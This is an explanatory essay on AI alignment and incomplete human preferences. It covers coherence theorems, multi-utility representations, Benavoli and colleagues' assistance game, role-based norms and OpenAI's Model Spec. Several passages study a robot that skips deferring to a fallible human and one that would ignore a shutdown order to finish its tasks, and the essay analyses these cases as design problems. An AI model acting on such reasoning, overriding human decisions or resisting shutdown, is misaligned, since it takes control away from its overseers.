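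AI safety researchers often cite "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes pursue a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another it could have followed. Thornley reviewed the theorems they cite and found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem establishes which preferences a utility function can represent, not whether an agent without one will pursue worse strategies. The complete class theorem does concern such strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness.

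One critic replied that the money pump argument against circular preferences, combined with the complete class theorem, amounts to a coherence theorem. But the money pump rules out only circular preferences, while the complete class theorem requires transitive ones. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but cannot rank A against C has intransitive preferences that are not circular.

### Representing a person with several functions

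A learner can represent gaps in a person's preferences by using a set of utility functions. It counts one option as better than another only if every function in the set agrees, much as Bernheim and Rangel rank two options only if people never reverse their choice between them. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who called completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared, "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. The paper proves that a family of functions, usually an infinite one, can faithfully represent incomplete preferences that meet certain other conditions.

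*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon, contains an example with two functions. Here are its numbers, applied to three jobs. The first function stresses interesting work and the second stresses time with family:

| Job | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Night clerk | 7.25 | 1.79 |
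| Surgeon | 9.47 | 3.05 |
| Teacher | 9.10 | 8.88 |

Both functions rank the surgeon's and the teacher's jobs above the clerk's, so the learner does too. It leaves the surgeon's and the teacher's jobs unranked relative to each other because the functions order them differently.

A weighted average of the functions would favor teaching unless the first function got more than 94% of the weight. But multiplying the first function by 100, which doesn't change its ranking, lowers that threshold to about 14%. The right scale can't be determined from the person's choices, because any change to a function that preserves its ranking fits those choices equally well.

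Benavoli and colleagues show that software can learn such a set. They simulated a person who made 100 choices using two hidden functions and could keep more than one option in each choice. The software recovered both functions up to changes of this kind.

A set of utility functions does not solve circular preferences. If every function ranks A above B and B above C, then every function ranks A above C. A learner that represents people this way still has to discard or explain away one preference in any circle.

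### When the functions disagree

A machine could ask the person whether they would rather be a surgeon or a teacher. This is reasonable if they have a preference that the machine has not learned yet. If they are torn, the question may lead them to construct a preference, and its wording may influence which one. The machine could also explain the two jobs and leave the decision open, but an employer's deadline may pass before the person decides.

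The machine could instead make only changes that raise every function. If it applies this rule to one decision at a time, it will miss opportunities. Suppose one change would raise the first function by 3 and lower the second by 1, and another would lower the first by 1 and raise the second by 3. Neither change raises both functions, so the machine makes neither, even though making both would raise each function by 2.

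The machine can avoid this loss by comparing whole plans. If it can also choose between plans at random, then any plan that no other plan or lottery beats on both functions has the highest score under some weighted average of them. A machine that chooses such a plan therefore behaves as if it had a single utility function, with weights that the person never supplied. This does not refute Thornley, since the person's preferences would have permitted other weights too. But it means that when the description of a person leaves the weights open, the machine still acts as if they were fixed.

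The remaining possibility is to choose by a further rule, but even simple rules allow different options. One rule allows any option that no other option beats on both functions. A second allows only options that come first on at least one function. Suppose the person could also become a medical lecturer, scoring 9.3 and 8. The first rule allows this job, but the second excludes it because it comes first on neither function, although it scores almost as well as the surgeon's job on one and the teacher's job on the other. Someone who likes compromises would choose the first rule, but neither function includes that preference. The person could supply the rule if they had a settled view about it, but otherwise the designer has to.

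### A robot that knows it may be wrong

Benavoli and colleagues are mainly interested in when a machine should let a human decide. In their assistance game, a robot's only goal is to maximise a human's utility, but it has to learn that utility from the preferences the human reports. The robot can carry out its proposal for changing the status quo, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then either accepts the proposal or switches the robot off.

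Suppose the robot thinks the proposal is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to the human, and the status quo is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 2, because the human accepts the proposal only when it is good. If the human picks the wrong option 40% of the time, deferring is worth only 0.8, and the robot does better by acting without permission. If the robot is certain that the proposal is worth 1, even a small chance of human error makes deferring worse than acting.

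Benavoli and colleagues prove the general version. Deferring to the human is always optimal for the robot when the human never errs and the robot is uncertain, and never optimal when the human sometimes errs and the robot is certain. When the human sometimes errs and the robot is uncertain, it depends on how large the errors and the uncertainty are. The robot therefore needs to be uncertain to defer to a fallible human, but uncertainty alone is not enough.

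The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. Robots that used only their best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. They conclude that designers should prefer methods that track uncertainty, even roughly. Answering questions can also take the human time and effort. In the example with the perfect human, the value of deferring is 1 higher than the value of acting, so the robot should ask only if the question reduces that value by less than 1.

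These results assume that the human has a single utility function. Suppose instead that the job-seeker has the two functions in the table and must always name a winner. They might average the functions in their head, with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. If *x* and *y* are the options, let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the leads of *x* over *y* on the two functions. If the first function's weight averages *t*, with a small standard deviation τ, the chance that they choose *x* is approximately

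Φ( [*t*Δ₁ + (1 − *t*)Δ₂] / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With an average weight of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05, they choose surgeon over teacher about one time in five. They never choose the clerk's job over either.

A robot trying to infer a single utility function would treat the person's occasional choice of surgery as an error. If it were also certain of its estimate, it would mistake the person's ambivalence for unreliability and stop deferring to them.

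Benavoli and colleagues argue that the data used to train today's AI systems have the same defect, because raters usually have to pick one of two replies even when they cannot compare them. They call the procedure "flawed from the start" and want raters to be able to say that two replies are incomparable. This would help with raters who know they are torn, but less with those who score the same reply differently on different occasions and may feel sure each time.

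If the human in the game can report incomparability and never errs, the utility functions never all rank another action above deferring. This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one. Where the functions disagree, the robot remains undecided and takes no action. The researchers assume that the human keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better, and this assumption preserves the status quo whenever the human cannot rank the two.

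The paper also gives up the continuity condition, so that the robot will obey an order to shut down. Suppose obeying earns a bonus of 100 and each completed task is worth 30. A robot with four tasks left gains 120 by ignoring the order. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks, and an infinite one would make the differences between tasks irrelevant, so the robot could no longer choose between them. Instead, the robot compares options first by obedience, and by the value of the tasks only if they tie, much as words in a dictionary are sorted by their second letter only if their first letters match. Utilities ordered this way are the "non-Archimedean" utilities of the paper's title.

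They suggest that designers build this priority in, because it is hard to learn from preference data. They would rank other moral rules the same way, but accept that this is much harder when a rule is vague or an action's effects are uncertain. For example, a robot that gave "do not kill" the same absolute priority might refuse to drive out for coffee, since driving always carries some risk of killing someone.

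### Norms for a role instead of one person's preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether preferences should be the target at all. They reject four assumptions, and say that most approaches to alignment make at least two of them:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- Being rational means maximising expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
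- An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible.
- It is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences as far as possible.

Ambitious value learning depends most directly on the third assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this assumption treats preferences as static, complete and independent of both context and other people. They also think people construct preferences from reasons and values, which a utility function leaves out. Two people might both rank a quiet job above a lucrative one, one because of a promise to a sick parent and the other out of laziness. If the parent recovers, only the first has a reason to reconsider, and a function that recorded just the rankings could not predict this difference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still use reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing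 to trade off their values.

For everything else, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with norms that suit their social roles. A system with a limited job would follow the standards of that job. A tax-preparation system, for example, has to be accurate, lawful and discreet, but does not need information about its user's career preferences. A general-purpose assistant would aim at the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards, and different systems could follow different ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present this as a research agenda with fairly brief arguments, and do not claim a decisive case for any part of it.

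Agreeing on norms also takes a procedure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask whose judgements should count, and prefer methods based on agreement to ones that add up preferences. But somebody still has to decide who is affected, how to word the proposals, and what happens if negotiations fail. People's judgements about norms can also be unstable, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments with philosophers showed.

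The proposal has an advantage, however, because norms have to specify much less than a utility function does. Drivers with different destinations can agree to keep to the same side of the road without ranking those destinations. A rule can also be good enough without being the only reasonable one, since driving on the left and driving on the right both work.

An assistant's role is harder to define without reference to a person's preferences, since a good assistant helps people get what they want. Suppose a financial adviser has a client who is torn between retiring early and leaving more money to their children. Under professional norms, the adviser should explain the consequences and let the client choose. Those norms don't settle which choice is better, but a human adviser rarely needs to know. An AI system that managed all of the client's affairs for decades would make many smaller decisions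 that favoured one aim or the other, and could not ask the client about every one.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, already combines fixed norms with deference to users. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address.

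OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries. Developers building on its models give directions within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). For example, users can ask a model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it predicts they would like to hear it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

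The Spec also takes a position on idealisation. In passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Suppose a user asks the model to send an angry email that they might later regret. The model can mention this and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A machine built to pursue its user's extrapolated volition, by contrast, might not send the email.

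This arrangement requires no utility function, and critics can examine OpenAI's choices because it publishes them. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that the five values often conflict, so the Spec is necessarily about trade-offs. He complains that in many of the new examples several principles support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The relative importance of the values matters in those cases, and if OpenAI doesn't specify it, the model's training will determine it less openly.

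Helping people reflect also gives the model influence over what they conclude. Mara's final view could depend on which argument she heard first, and even a model that left the decision to her would have to present one argument before the other.

### Whether the question can wait

Armstrong expects people to make their preferences consistent as they gain control over their own minds, and would rather choose a good utility function now than leave the result to chance. If he is right, these approaches only postpone the original question.

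The money pump supports this prediction for circular preferences. It gives much less support for gaps in preferences, because people can leave a gap open for life without losing anything by their own standards. This weakens Armstrong's argument for settling everything now.

But a powerful machine can force a choice even if its user's preferences don't change. Suppose a machine could stop its user from ageing, and the user cannot decide whether they want this. Waiting is not neutral, because the user will eventually die. Intervening may be hard to reverse in a different way, because after 300 years the user may no longer have the values they had when they were undecided.

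Even then, the machine needs an answer only to the current question. The user can decide about ageing without ranking every possible life, and may know more by the time the next decision comes. Postponing a question can therefore be better than answering it in advance, as long as the early decisions leave the later ones open. The designer has to specify which decisions the machine may make alone, when it must stop and ask, and what it does while it waits. These are value judgements too, but people can often see the effects of a bad rule about when to ask, and change it.

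This works less well as the machine's plans become harder to understand. If no human would have thought of a plan, a user asked to approve it has to rely largely on the machine's description. If the user also has no prior preference about the outcome, that description may determine their answer.
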